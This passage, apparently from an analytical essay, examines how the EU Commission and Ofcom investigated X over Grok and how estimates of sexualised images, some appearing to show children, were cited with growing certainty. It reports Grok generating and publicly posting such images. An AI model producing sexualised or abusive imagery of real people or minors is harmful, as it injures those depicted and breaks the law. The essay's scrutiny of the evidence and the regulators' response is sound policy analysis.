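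The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) contains no estimate, although the case opened four days after the totals appeared and they could have influenced it. The Commission was investigating the company's conduct, specifically whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to the platform. British law works in a similar way. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom can fine a company that fails in its legal duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom narrowed its case, which was still open, to X's duties on illegal content, and again cited no total.

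Early action therefore depended on evidence that the images existed, were easy to make and were spreading widely. Anyone could see this on X, because Grok posted its images in public. Most harm from chatbots happens in private conversations, where an estimate may be a regulator's only sign of the scale. The Grok case is weak evidence that governments would act as quickly on a harm they can't see, or could safely ignore its total.

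People also stated the totals with more certainty as they repeated them. In the week of December 2026 when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect, Vergnolle wrote that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse had been generated and spread on X. The Center had estimated the number of sexualised images that *appeared* to show children, and the true number could be well below 23,000. Vergnolle's argument that regulators should enforce the law doesn't depend on the larger claim, since sharing even one such image is illegal.

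A more careful count would help answer one of the demands the attorneys general made in January. They wrote that xAI's restrictions appeared to have reduced the number of images, and they asked the company for assurances that the safeguards were effective and would last. To answer them, someone would have to draw a new random sample of Grok's images and judge it by the same definition used for the old sample.
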